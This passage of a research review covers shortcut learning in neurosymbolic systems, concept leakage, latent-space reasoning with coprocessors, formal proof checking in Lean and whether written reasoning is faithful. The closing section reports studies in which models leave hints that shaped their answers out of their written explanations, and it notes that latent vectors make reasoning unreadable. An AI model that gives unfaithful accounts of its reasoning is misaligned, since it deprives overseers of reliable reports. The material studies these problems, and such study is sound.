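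Takemura and colleagues studied how hard it is to check a set of rules for definite shortcuts. A quick test is to swap two concept names and see whether the rules still hold. Any swap that works is a shortcut, but there can be shortcuts even when no single swap works. For example, with the pairs (1, 4), (2, 3) and (1, 3), and four different names from 1 to 4, the only readings that fit are the correct one and one that makes two swaps at once, which the test misses.

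They also proved that the general problem is coNP-complete. A shortcut is therefore easy to confirm once someone finds it, but no known algorithm can quickly rule out shortcuts for every set of rules. Their program searches exhaustively, while an earlier tool called countrss estimates the number of shortcuts. Both analyse a formal description of the task, but for real photographs, designers may not know which combinations of concepts the training data contain.

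### How often do networks take shortcuts?

Training may not find a shortcut even when one exists, so Bortolotti and colleagues trained several systems using only the final answers. The table shows F1 scores (maximum 1) for DeepProbLog with the correct rules and for a model that had to learn its own rules. Before scoring the learned concepts, they matched them to the true ones as well as they could.

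| Task | Correct rules: answers | Correct rules: concepts | Learned rules: answers | Learned rules: concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add two digits | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Say whether the sum is odd or even | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Classify scenes of two to four objects | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.99 | 0.19 |

The addition task has no shortcuts when the network reads the digits separately, and both systems learned the right concepts. The odd-or-even task needs only one bit from each digit, so a network can treat all even digits alike and all odd digits alike, and supplying the correct rules did not prevent this.

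A model that learns its rules can also learn one that fits the training data but fails on new cases. In one experiment, the training data contained every kind of pair except an even digit followed by an odd one. A model can fit these data by turning each digit into 0 for even or 1 for odd and subtracting the second from the first. This gives 0 for two even or two odd digits and 1 for an odd digit followed by an even one, but −1 for the missing kind of pair. The trained model scored 0.99 on familiar kinds of pairs and 0.01 on the missing kind. Adding labels for all the digits raised the score on the missing kind only to 0.40. That score reached 0.97 when the researchers also trained the rule layer directly on the true digits, so correct concepts alone did not lead the model to a rule that generalised.

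### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

Concept bottleneck models, which Koh and colleagues proposed in 2020, are a related design that usually does train on concept labels. As *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) sets out, an encoder *g* predicts the concepts and a classifier *f* predicts the answer from them:

*ĉ* = *g*(*x*)

*ŷ* = *f*(*ĉ*)

Since the answer depends only on the concept outputs *ĉ*, a person should be able to change the answer by correcting a wrong concept. But these outputs can carry extra information that the classifier learns to use, which researchers call leakage.

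Suppose the "green" output is 0.9 for green circles, 0.8 for green squares and 0.1 for anything red. If we count values above 0.5 as green, the output is always right. But the classifier that reads this output can also learn that a value between 0.5 and 0.85 means "square". If a person corrects a green square's value from 0.8 to 1, because the object is certainly green, the classifier then treats the square as a circle. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) warns that correcting concepts in a leaky model can lower its accuracy in this way.

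One way to reduce leakage is to round the concepts to 0 or 1, as the hard bottlenecks described in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) do. This would remove the difference between 0.8 and 0.9, but according to *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025), some leakage remains even with on-off concepts. The encoder could still pass extra information through a pattern of mistakes, such as marking some plain squares as striped.

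Leakage is easy to miss because it need not lower accuracy, as *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out. The paper's test starts with the concepts least related to the answer. If a classifier predicts the answer better from the model's versions of these concepts than from the true values, the model's versions contain extra information about the answer. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) instead shuffles the concept labels between images and retrains the model. The shuffled labels reveal nothing about the image or the answer, so a model that still predicts the answer well must pass information in some other way. The paper's own design showed no sign of leakage in its tests, while an existing design whose classifier reads continuous concept values leaked strongly.

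A model can have a low leakage score even if its concepts do not control the answer. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured leakage as how much more each predicted concept reveals about the answer than the concept's true value does. The score was 0.052 for a standard bottleneck, 0.098 and 0.108 for two variants, and 0.002 for a fourth model, ECBM. But ECBM predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts, so extra information about the answer need not pass through them. These figures come from one training run per design.

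Leakage can also improve predictions when the list of concepts leaves out something important. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) observes that some models lose much of their accuracy when their classifier can use only the listed concepts. The extra information is less useful to a logic program, whose rules cannot refer to information that has no name.

### Tangled concepts and wrong names

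Leakage is a form of entanglement, because the "green" output also carries information about shape. The digit swap can happen without entanglement. A network could have one neuron for each digit, with no overlap or duplication, and still connect the neuron for 1 to the name "2". Weak supervision causes the swap, because the answers do not determine the names. Likewise, the theorem about hue and size showed that unlabelled data cannot identify the factors behind a picture.

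When a network uses a separate neuron for each concept, a wrongly named neuron is easier to find and correct. Someone could show the network several images of a 1, see that the same neuron responds each time, and rename that neuron "1". Marconato and colleagues caution that renaming works only if the network distinguishes the concepts. If it maps images of both 1 and 2 to the same neuron, renaming cannot separate them.

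Concept labels have the opposite limitation. They can correct a swap, but concept bottleneck models leak even with labels. Fracture can also make labels less effective, because labels for green circles may not correct a separate mechanism for green squares.

A small labelled test set can help distinguish the two problems. If the network reads every 1 as a 2, whatever the other image shows, it has learned the wrong name for that digit. If its answer for the 1 changes when the other image changes, it has mixed the two inputs.

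### What the remedies cost

Concept labels are the most direct remedy, and the number needed depends on how the network reads its input. If it reads each digit separately, labels for the digits 1 and 2 are enough to identify all four digits in the two-pair example, because the sums determine the other two. If it reads the whole scene at once, the worst case requires labels for every combination of concepts, which is about a million for 20 on-off concepts.

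Prototypes can reduce the number of labels needed. The designer labels a few examples of each concept, and the network classifies new inputs by their distance from the average of those examples. This requires examples of the same concept to lie close together in the network's activation space. Vision-language models can also supply labels, but they sometimes misidentify basic visual concepts. Marconato and colleagues found that concept labels and prototypes each removed every shortcut on simple arithmetic and object tasks, but neither removed them all on a driving task.

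**Additional tasks.** Training on several tasks requires more answers but no concept labels. It works only if the new task distinguishes readings that the old one allowed. Suppose the network in the two-pair example must also give the product of the digits. This rules out the original swap, because 1 × 4 is not 2 × 3. But swapping 1 with 4 changes neither the sum nor the product. Marconato and colleagues state that sums and products together remove every shortcut in a similar example with the pairs (4, 5) and (3, 2), but this is mistaken, since swapping 4 with 5 still fits both. The difference would be a better second task, because only 1 and 4, in that order, have a sum of 5 and a difference of −3.

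Architectural separation, in which the network reads each object separately, requires no labels and can remove many shortcuts. For the program that reports whether two bits differ, it reduces the number of shortcuts from 15 to one, leaving only the shortcut that swaps 0 and 1 everywhere. In a street scene, another system must first find the objects, and its mistakes affect every later step.

Training penalties that need no labels have a similar limit. Requiring a network to reconstruct its input from its concepts discourages it from reading 1 and 2 as the same digit, but it can swap them and still reconstruct both. On the odd-or-even task, Bortolotti and colleagues found that reconstruction and two other penalties, alone or combined, did not improve the concept scores, although one of them, contrastive learning, made the network less likely to merge different digits.

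A designer who cannot remove the shortcuts can at least estimate which concepts they affect. A method called bears trains several concept extractors, typically five to ten, and encourages them to assign different meanings to the concepts. A concept is more likely to be reliable when the extractors agree on it.

The network must represent this uncertainty jointly for all the concepts. If it gives equal weight to the correct reading and the original swap, then for images of 1 and 4 it should give 50% to (1, 4) and 50% to (2, 3), so that the sum is always 5. But many systems store a separate probability for each digit, so they would give 25% each to (1, 4), (1, 3), (2, 4) and (2, 3), and the sum would be wrong half the time. The newer method NeSyDM avoids this with a single diffusion model that fills in the concepts step by step, so later choices can depend on earlier ones.

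Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf instead average one trained model's predictions over all the relabellings that preserve the answers. With the eight relabellings in the two-pair example, images of 1 and 4 would have a 25% chance each of being (1, 4), (4, 1), (2, 3) or (3, 2), so the answer would still be 5. For the new pair (1, 3), the answers 3, 4, 6 and 7 would be equally likely, whereas the swapped network gives 6 with high confidence. In tests on handwritten digits, the method's probabilities were more accurate than those of an ensemble whose members were trained to disagree. The method needs only one model, but the designer must know the symmetries, and they must hold for the data.

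These estimates can also reduce the number of labels needed, because the designer can ask a person about the most uncertain concepts first. Takemura and colleagues proved that this number grows only logarithmically with the number of possible readings in favourable cases, but in the worst case a person may have to label every ambiguous concept. The order of labelling also matters, because one label can determine another. In the two-pair example, once someone has labelled a 1, the sum determines the reading of 4. Labelling a 4 next would add nothing, while labelling a 2 or a 3 would settle the rest.

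## What happens when a deliberation network shares hidden states with a language model?

A logic program can only use concepts that have names. If the deliberation module is a neural network, concepts do not need names, because training can adapt the module and the language model to exchange vectors directly. This removes the problem of wrong names but makes it hard to tell whether the vectors carry any reasoning.

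### Thinking without words

Language models usually deliberate by writing a chain of thought, so every intermediate result must be written as text. Each GPT-2 token is one of about 50,000, so it carries at most 16 bits. GPT-2's hidden state has 768 numbers, or 12,288 bits at 16 bits each. Many of those bits may hold nothing useful, but a vector can represent several options at once instead of only one.

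Sharing vectors also makes training easier. A vector changes smoothly, so gradient descent can use the error in the final answer to adjust every earlier step. Choosing a token prevents this because, like a strict true-or-false output, it provides no usable gradient.

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, applied this idea to a single network. A language model normally turns its last hidden state into a token and takes that token's embedding as its next input. Their method, Coconut, uses the hidden state itself as the next input. They call each hidden state used this way a continuous thought.

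When trained on questions and answers alone, GPT-2 with continuous thoughts scored 14.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, compared with 16.5% when it answered directly. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) points out that nobody can supervise the continuous-thought vectors directly. Hao and colleagues therefore used a curriculum that began with written solutions and replaced one more written step with two continuous thoughts at each stage. This raised the score to 34.1%, still below the 42.9% for written reasoning.

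Coconut did better on ProsQA, a set of logic questions that require finding a path through a network of made-up categories. It scored 97.0%, compared with 77.5% for written reasoning. Hao and colleagues suggested that the continuous thoughts carry out a breadth-first search, which explores several paths at once. But their controls, trained with the same curriculum, did almost as well. A model with fixed "pause" tokens in place of the thoughts scored 96.6%, and one with nothing in their place scored 95.5%. On GSM8K these controls reached only 24.1% and 21.6%, so the thoughts seem to help with arithmetic.

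Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, found the same search-like pattern in a model with pause tokens. They also removed the thoughts from trained GPT-2 models. CODI, a related method in the table, compresses written reasoning into vectors.

| Model | ProsQA | ProsQA, thoughts removed | GSM8K | GSM8K, thoughts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
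| Coconut, curriculum stages partly mixed | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Pause tokens | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |

Removing Coconut's thoughts hurt its performance on arithmetic but not on ProsQA. Unexpectedly, removing the thoughts improved arithmetic for the model in the second row. Removal can also mislead when other circuits take over the removed part's function, as backup attention heads did in GPT-2. Aswal and colleagues therefore also copied thoughts from one question into the model's run on another. In arithmetic, copying all of Coconut's thoughts restored the first question's output better than copying any other part they tested. On ProsQA, copying the thoughts had no effect.

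These results count against the broad claim in *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) that Coconut's vectors are mainly placeholders. How much a model relies on these vectors depends on the task and the training. In *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (2026), a combination of training changes raised accuracy from 0.90 to 0.96, and a score for how much the answers responded to the reasoning rose from 0.10 to 0.28.

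### A second network that reads the cache

In Coconut, the same hidden states have to serve both next-word prediction and reasoning. Coda-Forno, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring System 1 and 2 communication for latent reasoning in LLMs*, call this a "representational tug-of-war". One way to avoid it is to use a separate network for deliberation.

*Deliberation in Latent Space via Differentiable Cache Augmentation* (Liu, Pfeiffer and colleagues, 2024) connects such a network, called a coprocessor, to a language model's key-value cache. Each attention layer in a transformer computes a key and a value for every token. For later tokens, the layer compares their queries with these keys to determine how much of each value to use. The model stores the keys and values in the cache, so the cache holds all the information from earlier tokens that is available when processing later ones.

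The design works in three steps:

1. The language model reads the prompt *x* and fills its cache.
2. The coprocessor, which has the same architecture, reads the cache and a set of trainable placeholder vectors called soft tokens. In a single pass, it outputs one latent vector for each soft token.
3. The language model adds these vectors, *z*, to its context and continues the text.

Training adjusts the coprocessor and the soft tokens to maximise the average of

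log *p*(*y* | *x*, *z*)

where *y* is the text that follows. The language model stays frozen, so it still works normally without the coprocessor. Each set of latent vectors has to help predict the next 16 tokens, which discourages the coprocessor from working only on the next word.

With 64 latent vectors, Google's Gemma-2 2B scored 31.4% on GSM8K, up from 21.4%, without training specifically on maths problems. With 32 vectors it scored 26.8%, compared with 22.4% for pause tokens trained on the same data. Pause tokens are identical for every prompt, so this suggests that computing the vectors from the prompt helps. But the coprocessor is a second network, and the original Gemma had neither its weights nor the extra training, so Liu and colleagues could not tell how much of the gain came from having a separate module for deliberation.

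### Controls with the same data and latent vectors

Coda-Forno and colleagues rebuilt the design with GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and Qwen-3 (0.6 billion), using 16 latent vectors. They also tried two ways to improve communication. In the frozen variant, the coprocessor adds its own keys and values to the cache at every layer, whereas the original design feeds in its vectors only at the first layer. The joint variant keeps the original connection but trains both networks together, so the language model can learn to use the vectors.

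They compared these systems with two single networks trained on the same amount of text. One was the ordinary language model, and the other had 16 soft tokens of its own. The table shows average accuracy on five benchmarks of common sense and basic science.

| System | GPT-2 | Qwen-3 |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 47.5% | 40.7% |
| One network with soft tokens | 48.1% | 40.7% |
| Original coprocessor | 44.8% | 42.8% |
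| Frozen variant | 46.3% | 47.2% |
| Joint variant | 48.5% | 49.4% |

On GPT-2, the joint system beat the single network with soft tokens by only 0.4 points, despite having about twice as many weights. The original coprocessor did worse than training GPT-2 for longer. On Qwen-3, however, the joint system beat the soft-token control by 8.7 points, and the frozen variant beat it by 6.5.

Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that current two-network designs mostly add computation, and do so inefficiently. Their main evidence is that a single GPT-2 with soft tokens predicted text better than the joint system. The single model had 254 million parameters, about as many as the two networks combined. The comparison somewhat favours the single model, because the coprocessor started from random weights and had to learn to work with a network that was already trained. The comparison also measured only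 next-token prediction, not benchmark accuracy or reasoning.

The researchers did not train a matched Qwen-3 of about 1.2 billion parameters because it would have cost too much. The lead on Qwen-3 could therefore come from the extra weights, the separate module or a weak control, and the GPT-2 comparison cannot settle which. Continued training lowered Qwen-3's benchmark scores, and freezing the model prevents this damage. But the original coprocessor also left Qwen-3 frozen and gained only 2.1 points, while the joint system retrained it and scored highest. The claim of inefficiency is therefore well supported for GPT-2, but the Qwen-3 benchmarks neither confirm nor refute it.

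### Arithmetic and number puzzles

Reasoning tests give the conclusion more support. Coda-Forno and colleagues trained each system on GSM8K and ProsQA with Coconut's curriculum and 12 latent vectors.

| System | GSM8K, GPT-2 | GSM8K, Qwen-3 | ProsQA, GPT-2 | ProsQA, Qwen-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network with soft tokens | 26.5% | 38.5% | 97.7% | 99.5% |
| Original coprocessor | 16.5% | 22.4% | 52.6% | 81.0% |
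| Frozen variant | 12.0% | 24.0% | 54.1% | 79.0% |
| Joint variant | 31.5% | 38.6% | 99.0% | 99.5% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | – | 97.0% | – |

On Qwen-3, the second network added almost nothing, even though it doubled the number of weights. On GPT-2, the joint system beat the soft-token control by five points on GSM8K, but the 254-million-parameter model was not tested on this task. Coconut did slightly better with one network, although it needs a separate pass for each thought. With 12 latent vectors, it needs about 13 passes, compared with three for the joint system.

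The two systems with a frozen language model did badly, possibly because a language model has to learn to use the messages. Another possible explanation is that the soft-token control could adapt its main network to the maths problems, while the frozen systems could not.

Coda-Forno and colleagues also used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Its difficulty is easy to control. For example, 19, 36, 55 and 7 can make 65 with 55 + 36 − 7 − 19. With the four basic operations, there are 192 ways to combine three numbers, 7,680 for four and 430,080 for five, counting reordered versions separately. Every system's accuracy fell sharply as the puzzles used more numbers. Adding latent vectors, up to eight, helped slightly, and the single network with soft tokens was only slightly less accurate.

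Predictions on ordinary text kept improving as the number of latent vectors increased, but accuracy on GSM8K stayed roughly flat and sometimes fell. The vectors can evidently help with next-word prediction without making reasoning more reliable.

### Latent vectors that overlap

If the latent vectors divided a problem into steps, one might expect different vectors to vary along different directions. To test this, Coda-Forno and colleagues found the smallest subspace that contained 97% of one latent vector's variation across examples. They calculated the share of another vector's variation that lay in that subspace. If the first vector varies only along (1, 0) and the second only along (0.8, 0.6), the share is 0.8² = 0.64.

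The average share was 0.987 after training on ordinary text, 0.914 on GSM8K and 0.938 on four-number Countdown. The subspaces had only about 2, 161 and 60 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, respectively, so random directions would give shares of about 0.003, 0.21 and 0.08.

Coda-Forno and colleagues interpret the overlap as redundancy, but it could have other explanations. Two latent vectors could store different intermediate results in the same format, just as two program variables can both hold integers. Because the vectors occupy separate positions in the context, they could share directions without interfering. A strong common signal could also hide small differences that matter, as the easy feature did in Lampinen and colleagues' networks.

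Coda-Forno and colleagues then tried to force the vectors apart. After scaling each of the *N* latent vectors to length 1, they added this penalty to the training loss, multiplied by a strength λ:

(1 / (*N*(*N* − 1))) Σ (*z*ᵢ · *z*ⱼ)²

The sum runs over all pairs of different vectors, and the penalty is zero when they are all at right angles to each other. On four-number Countdown with 16 latent vectors, setting λ to 3 raised accuracy from 51.1% to 62.6%. The average overlap fell to 0.55, and accuracy now rose steadily with the number of vectors.

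The same penalty worsened predictions of ordinary text, more so at higher strengths. It also did not consistently improve GSM8K accuracy, which stayed around 30%. Coda-Forno and colleagues suspect that the curriculum already groups the vectors by reasoning step, and that vectors within a step may need to be similar.

A network could partly satisfy the penalty by adding a different constant to each latent vector, which would separate the vectors without giving them different functions. The drop in overlap suggests that the network did more than this, because overlap measures how the vectors vary between examples, and adding constants doesn't change that variation. However, the drop doesn't show what each vector represents.

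### Does the receiver use the message?

A message can improve accuracy even if its content is irrelevant, because training the connection may itself improve the receiving model. Wu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Draft-KV*, test for this by swapping messages between questions. They compare the receiver's accuracy with the right message (*A*_M), with a message from an unrelated question (*A*_D) and with no message (*A*_R):

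System gain = *A*_M − *A*_R

Pairing gain = *A*_M − *A*_D

They applied the test to two existing methods that pass cached states between language models. In the clearest case, communication raised accuracy by 15.44 points, but the right message was only 0.42 points better than an unrelated one. That difference never exceeded 0.60 points across five combinations of method and dataset. For one method, replacing the sender with a larger model raised the sender's own accuracy by 29.85 points but the system's by only 3.54.

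Their own design does pass on content. The sender first drafts an answer, and a small trained connection translates the keys and values from that draft for the receiver, while both models stay frozen. With an 8-billion-parameter sender and a 0.5-billion-parameter receiver, accuracy on a general-knowledge test was 78.0% with the right message, 36.4% with the wrong one and 37.5% with none.

This shows that two separately trained models can exchange useful hidden states through little more than linear maps, even though nobody made their representations separable first. But the draft may already contain the answer, so the receiver could just be reading it out. The system could also outperform both models when each held different evidence, which more strongly suggests real cooperation. The message-swap test would also show whether the gains from a coprocessor depend on the content of its latent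 vectors.

### Keeping the fast and slow paths apart

Another option is not to share hidden states. In *AI Mental Models*, Anthony (2026) built a tiny network with separate paths for intuition and deliberation. It predicts how people's answers to 64 syllogisms, including their mistakes, are distributed over nine possible responses. One syllogism might ask what follows from "all A are B" and "some B are C".

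Both paths receive the same 29 hand-coded inputs, but the deliberation path never receives the intuition path's hidden state. The deliberation path computes five small candidate states and combines them with a learned gate. On syllogisms left out of training, its predictions correlated at 0.815 with human answers, compared with 0.727 for the intuition path's predictions (*p* = 0.010).

The deliberation path has 470 parameters and the intuition path 165, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of deliberation. An ordinary network with one hidden layer reached 0.711. Deliberation's lead over it was not statistically significant with only five test splits (*p* = 0.192). The whole two-path model has 635 parameters, about a quarter of the ordinary network's 2,505.

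The deliberation path's internal division of labour is easier to see than a language model's. In one run, removing one state reduced the correlation from 0.85 to 0.26, while removing another changed nothing. A third state mostly produced the answer "some A are not C". Similar roles appeared with other random starts, but in different states. Anthony shows that a small deliberation path can develop specialised parts when it reads clean inputs. Since the paths do not communicate, the experiment cannot show whether sharing hidden states would have helped or harmed them.

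Two modules can also be connected through their outputs. In *Reasoning in machine vision by learning fast and slow thinking*, Saeed, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained fast networks to outline objects in images. A slow module then refines the candidate outlines by reinforcement learning while the fast networks stay fixed. An outline has the same meaning in both modules, so neither has to decode the other's activations. The method improved on the previous best results for locating prostate cancer by 20.7 percentage points, which shows that slow refinement can help without shared hidden states.

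Wang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?*, propose passing even less. A fast system that uses little compute predicts how useful each possible action would be, and a slow system that uses much more carries out only those that score above a threshold. If one action in five is useful and a prediction takes 1% as much compute as an action, perfect screening would cut total compute to 21% of what carrying out every action would take. Real predictors make mistakes, so this is a best case.

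They describe three interfaces between the systems besides this threshold:

- The knowledge interface determines what the fast system learns from the slow one's solutions.
- The representation interface determines whether the fast system sees the slow system's internal features or encodes each case independently.
- The feedback interface determines which outcomes train the fast system, and so which of its own mistakes it can detect.

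According to Wang and colleagues, using the slow system's features makes the fast system more accurate but gives it the same blind spots. The coprocessor studies did not test this trade-off in the representation interface. Suppose each system misjudges 10% of cases. Both will misjudge the same case 1% of the time if their mistakes are independent, but 10% of the time if they share every blind spot. Separate encoders do not guarantee independent mistakes, because both systems may learn from the same flawed data.

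### Planning over states nobody can read

MuZero, a DeepMind system from 2019, shows that deliberation can work well on learned hidden states. It reached superhuman play in Go, chess and shogi without receiving the rules for its internal search. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) describes a model with three learned functions:

*s* = *h*(*o*)

(*r*, *s*′) = *g*(*s*, *a*)

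(*p*, *v*) = *f*(*s*)

The first function turns an observation *o*, such as a board position, into a hidden state *s*. The second predicts the reward *r* and the next hidden state after an action *a*. The third predicts which actions are promising (the policy *p*) and how well the game will go (the value *v*). A conventional search program uses these functions to explore possible sequences of moves.

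The search uses only the reward, policy and value, so it never has to interpret the hidden state. Training fixes the meanings of these quantities by comparing them with real rewards, the search's own choices and later results, respectively. If we multiplied every hidden state by an invertible matrix and adjusted the three functions to match, the search would choose the same moves. A coprocessor has no quantities with fixed meanings like these, because it is trained only to make the final text more likely.

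Making the states more readable also seems to have little effect on performance. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) trained MuZero to reconstruct its observations from the hidden state as well. The model became slightly more accurate, but its behaviour did not change in any important way. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) found that the hidden states were better in board games than in Atari games, and that planning could correct some of the model's errors.

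*What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) found that MuZero's learned model often misjudges ways of playing that differ from those in its training data. Suppose a familiar move is worth 0.6 and the model predicts 0.58, while an unfamiliar move is worth 0.2 but the model predicts 0.8. A search that relied on these predictions would choose the worse move. MuZero's policy helps to prevent this by steering the search towards familiar moves, where the model is more accurate. This also limits how far planning can improve on the policy, because the search will rarely explore a good move to which the policy gives a low probability.

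This failure resembles the earlier cases in which networks gave the same outputs on familiar inputs but different outputs on new ones. Entanglement may not have caused it, since a model with neatly separated representations could also be wrong about positions that were new to it.

### Is entanglement the cause?

The main evidence that entanglement causes the coprocessors' weak gains is the Countdown experiment, where using a penalty to force the latent vectors apart improved accuracy by 11.5 points. This is better evidence than the overlap alone, because Coda-Forno and colleagues changed the vectors instead of only measuring them. But the penalty also slowed learning at first and made it continue for longer, so another penalty with the same effect on training might have worked as well.

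On GSM8K, the penalty did not help, but the curriculum raised the joint system's accuracy from 11.2% to 31.5%. A score for how distinctly the latent vectors clustered, on a scale from −1 to 1, rose only from −0.05 to 0.02. A better training signal can therefore improve accuracy substantially even when the vectors remain poorly separated. The study measured overlap between messages, which is different from entanglement in the language model that receives them. Entanglement accompanies the weak gains, but there is no good evidence yet that it causes them.

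A direct test would need language models that differ in entanglement but not in size or ability. Researchers could train them on sequences with known hidden factors, like the five processes that Shai and colleagues used, and encourage one model to separate the factors and the other to mix them. The two models should predict the sequences equally well. Each would then get an identical coprocessor, and each would also need a single-network control with the same total number of weights, data and latent vectors. If *A* is accuracy on a reasoning task, the quantity to measure is

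(*A*_dual − *A*_single) for separated factors − (*A*_dual − *A*_single) for mixed factors

If separation raises accuracy from 50% to 60% in both the dual and the single system, the difference between their gains is zero, because separation helps reasoning in general rather than the exchange of hidden states specifically. If only the dual system improves, the difference is 10 points. A further control should use a penalty that slows training equally without separating the representations.

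Swapping messages between questions would then show whether the improvement depends on their content. Researchers could also change one factor in a message, such as a single number in a Countdown puzzle, and check whether the answer changes to match. If swapping the coprocessor's messages makes no difference even when the factors are separated, the language model is not using them, and the problem is more likely to lie in the training objective than in the shape of the representation.

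## Does exchanging words or formal statements avoid the problem?

In many AI systems that deliberate well, the components exchange text rather than hidden states. This is the strongest objection to the idea that entangled representations prevent a network from working with a deliberation module. If a network can output its premises as words or symbols, nobody has to locate a concept such as "green" in its activations.

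A chain of thought is the simplest such interface. In a tool call, a language model writes a request in an agreed format, an ordinary program carries it out, and the result becomes part of the model's input. One such program is a proof assistant, which checks mathematical proofs written in a formal language.

A tool or proof assistant receives only text, so rotating a model's hidden layers and adjusting its weights to match would not change the request the tool receives. A chain of thought separates the steps less completely, because the model can use both the words and the cached keys and values from its earlier tokens.

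### One exchange with a proof checker

Lean is a programming language and proof assistant that mathematicians use widely. Suppose a model has to prove in Lean that 0 + *n* = *n* for every natural number *n*. Lean defines addition by two rules, which depend on the second number:

*a* + 0 = *a*

*a* + (*b* + 1) = (*a* + *b*) + 1

These rules give *n* + 0 = *n* immediately, but 0 + *n* = *n* takes more work. An exchange could go like this:

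1. The model proposes `rfl`, a command that proves an equation if both sides are equal by definition.
2. Lean rejects the command and returns an error. Neither rule applies yet, because *n* could be 0 or one more than another number.
3. The model proposes induction instead, which splits the goal into two cases. The case 0 + 0 = 0 follows from the definition. In the other case, the model can assume 0 + *n* = *n* and must prove 0 + (*n* + 1) = *n* + 1. The definition turns the left side into (0 + *n*) + 1, and the assumption turns that into *n* + 1.
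4. Lean checks both cases and accepts the proof.

*Fix, Not Just Resample* (2026) describes a system that builds such repairs into a search. It takes the highest-priority unfinished proof from a queue, asks a model for several possible next steps and runs each in Lean. If Lean rejects a step, the system tries a limited number of repairs before discarding it, whereas an ordinary search discards it immediately. With eight proposals and two repairs for each, an unfinished proof needs at most 8 + 8 × 2 = 24 checks before the search moves on.

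Error messages can also mislead a model. *Sage* (2026), which presents a system for translating mathematical statements into Lean, notes that one early typo can trigger dozens of later errors, and that a model given all of them tends to rewrite correct code. The system therefore passes on only the first five errors and tells the model to start with the first.

Models can learn to use this feedback better. In *Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback*, Wang, Chess and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of 260,000 faulty proofs with Lean's messages, corrected versions and explanations in plain language. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on this dataset repaired more proofs at the first attempt than the strongest open-source model they compared it with.

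### A result from November 2026

According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), AI could generate Lean code by September 2026, so people no longer needed to write it themselves. Anthropic had just formalised the whole proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean.

In November, Anthropic released a proof by its model Claude of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the famous conjecture P ≠ NP. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains the result with two functions of a matrix. For a 2-by-2 matrix with rows (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*), the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. The number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the determinant of an *n*-by-*n* matrix grows only polynomially with *n*. Claude proved that the permanent needs at least

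2^(*c*(log *n*)^(4/3))

operations for large *n*, where *c* is a positive constant. Any polynomial *n*^*k* equals 2^(*k* log *n*), and (log *n*)^(4/3) eventually exceeds *k* log *n* for every *k*, so no polynomial number of operations is enough.

The paper has 70 pages, 73,000 lines of Lean and no human author, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 in *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026). Less than four hours later, OpenAI released its own proof, which took a different route and had 440,000 lines of Lean. Any entanglement in these networks did not stop them from producing very long chains of exact reasoning.

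### Why a formal interface works

Lean's symbols are public and have fixed rules. Addition obeys the same two rules in every proof, no matter how the network that wrote the proof represents addition internally. Lean can also check the proof without access to the network. If the network confuses two concepts, this usually leads to a rejected step rather than a false theorem.

A checker also makes an unreliable network useful. Suppose a model finds a correct proof in 10% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of 44 attempts succeeds is

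1 − 0.9⁴⁴ ≈ 99%

and Lean picks out the successful one. Without a checker, someone would have 44 answers, about four of them right, and no easy way to tell which.

Entanglement can still make proofs harder to find in such a system. If it lowers the success rate from 10% to 5%, the model needs about twice as many attempts. If it causes the same misunderstanding every time, more attempts may not help. The finished proof does not show how many attempts failed because of entanglement.

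### What a checker cannot check

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. 新智元 notes that for VP ≠ VNP, a person still has to compare the formal definitions and assumptions with those in the paper.

Lean can verify a proof even when the formal statement mistranslates the original question. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so Lean accepts a proof that 3 − 5 = 0. If a model translated a question about a bank balance into natural numbers, Lean could verify that a customer who had 3 euros and spent 5 owes nothing. This mistake resembles a reasoning shortcut.

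Most tasks have no formal checker. Lean can verify that a rule about green squares leads to a certain action, but not that the object in a photograph is green. *Lie to Me* (2026), a study of written reasoning, notes that translating a problem into symbols works for structured tasks but is not feasible for open-ended reasoning.

### Does written reasoning report the computation?

Without a checker, people may try to judge an answer by reading the model's chain of thought. This works only if the text is faithful, meaning it reflects the computation that produced the answer.

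One way to test whether a model relies on its written reasoning is to cut the reasoning short, insert a mistake or paraphrase a step, and see whether the answer changes. If an inserted mistake doesn't change the answer, the model may not have relied on that step, or it may have noticed the mistake and corrected it.

Another test plants a hint in the question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the model chooses B only when the hint is present, the hint influenced it, and a faithful explanation should mention the hint. In a 2025 test by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

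*Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) describes a later experiment by Mirtaheri and Belkin, who trained probes on a model's activations recorded before it wrote any reasoning. These probes predicted whether the model would use a hint, and they did so as well as a language model that read the entire chain of thought. Probes on activations from after the reasoning did even better. The activations therefore contain information about the hint's influence that the text may leave out, although the model may not use that information.

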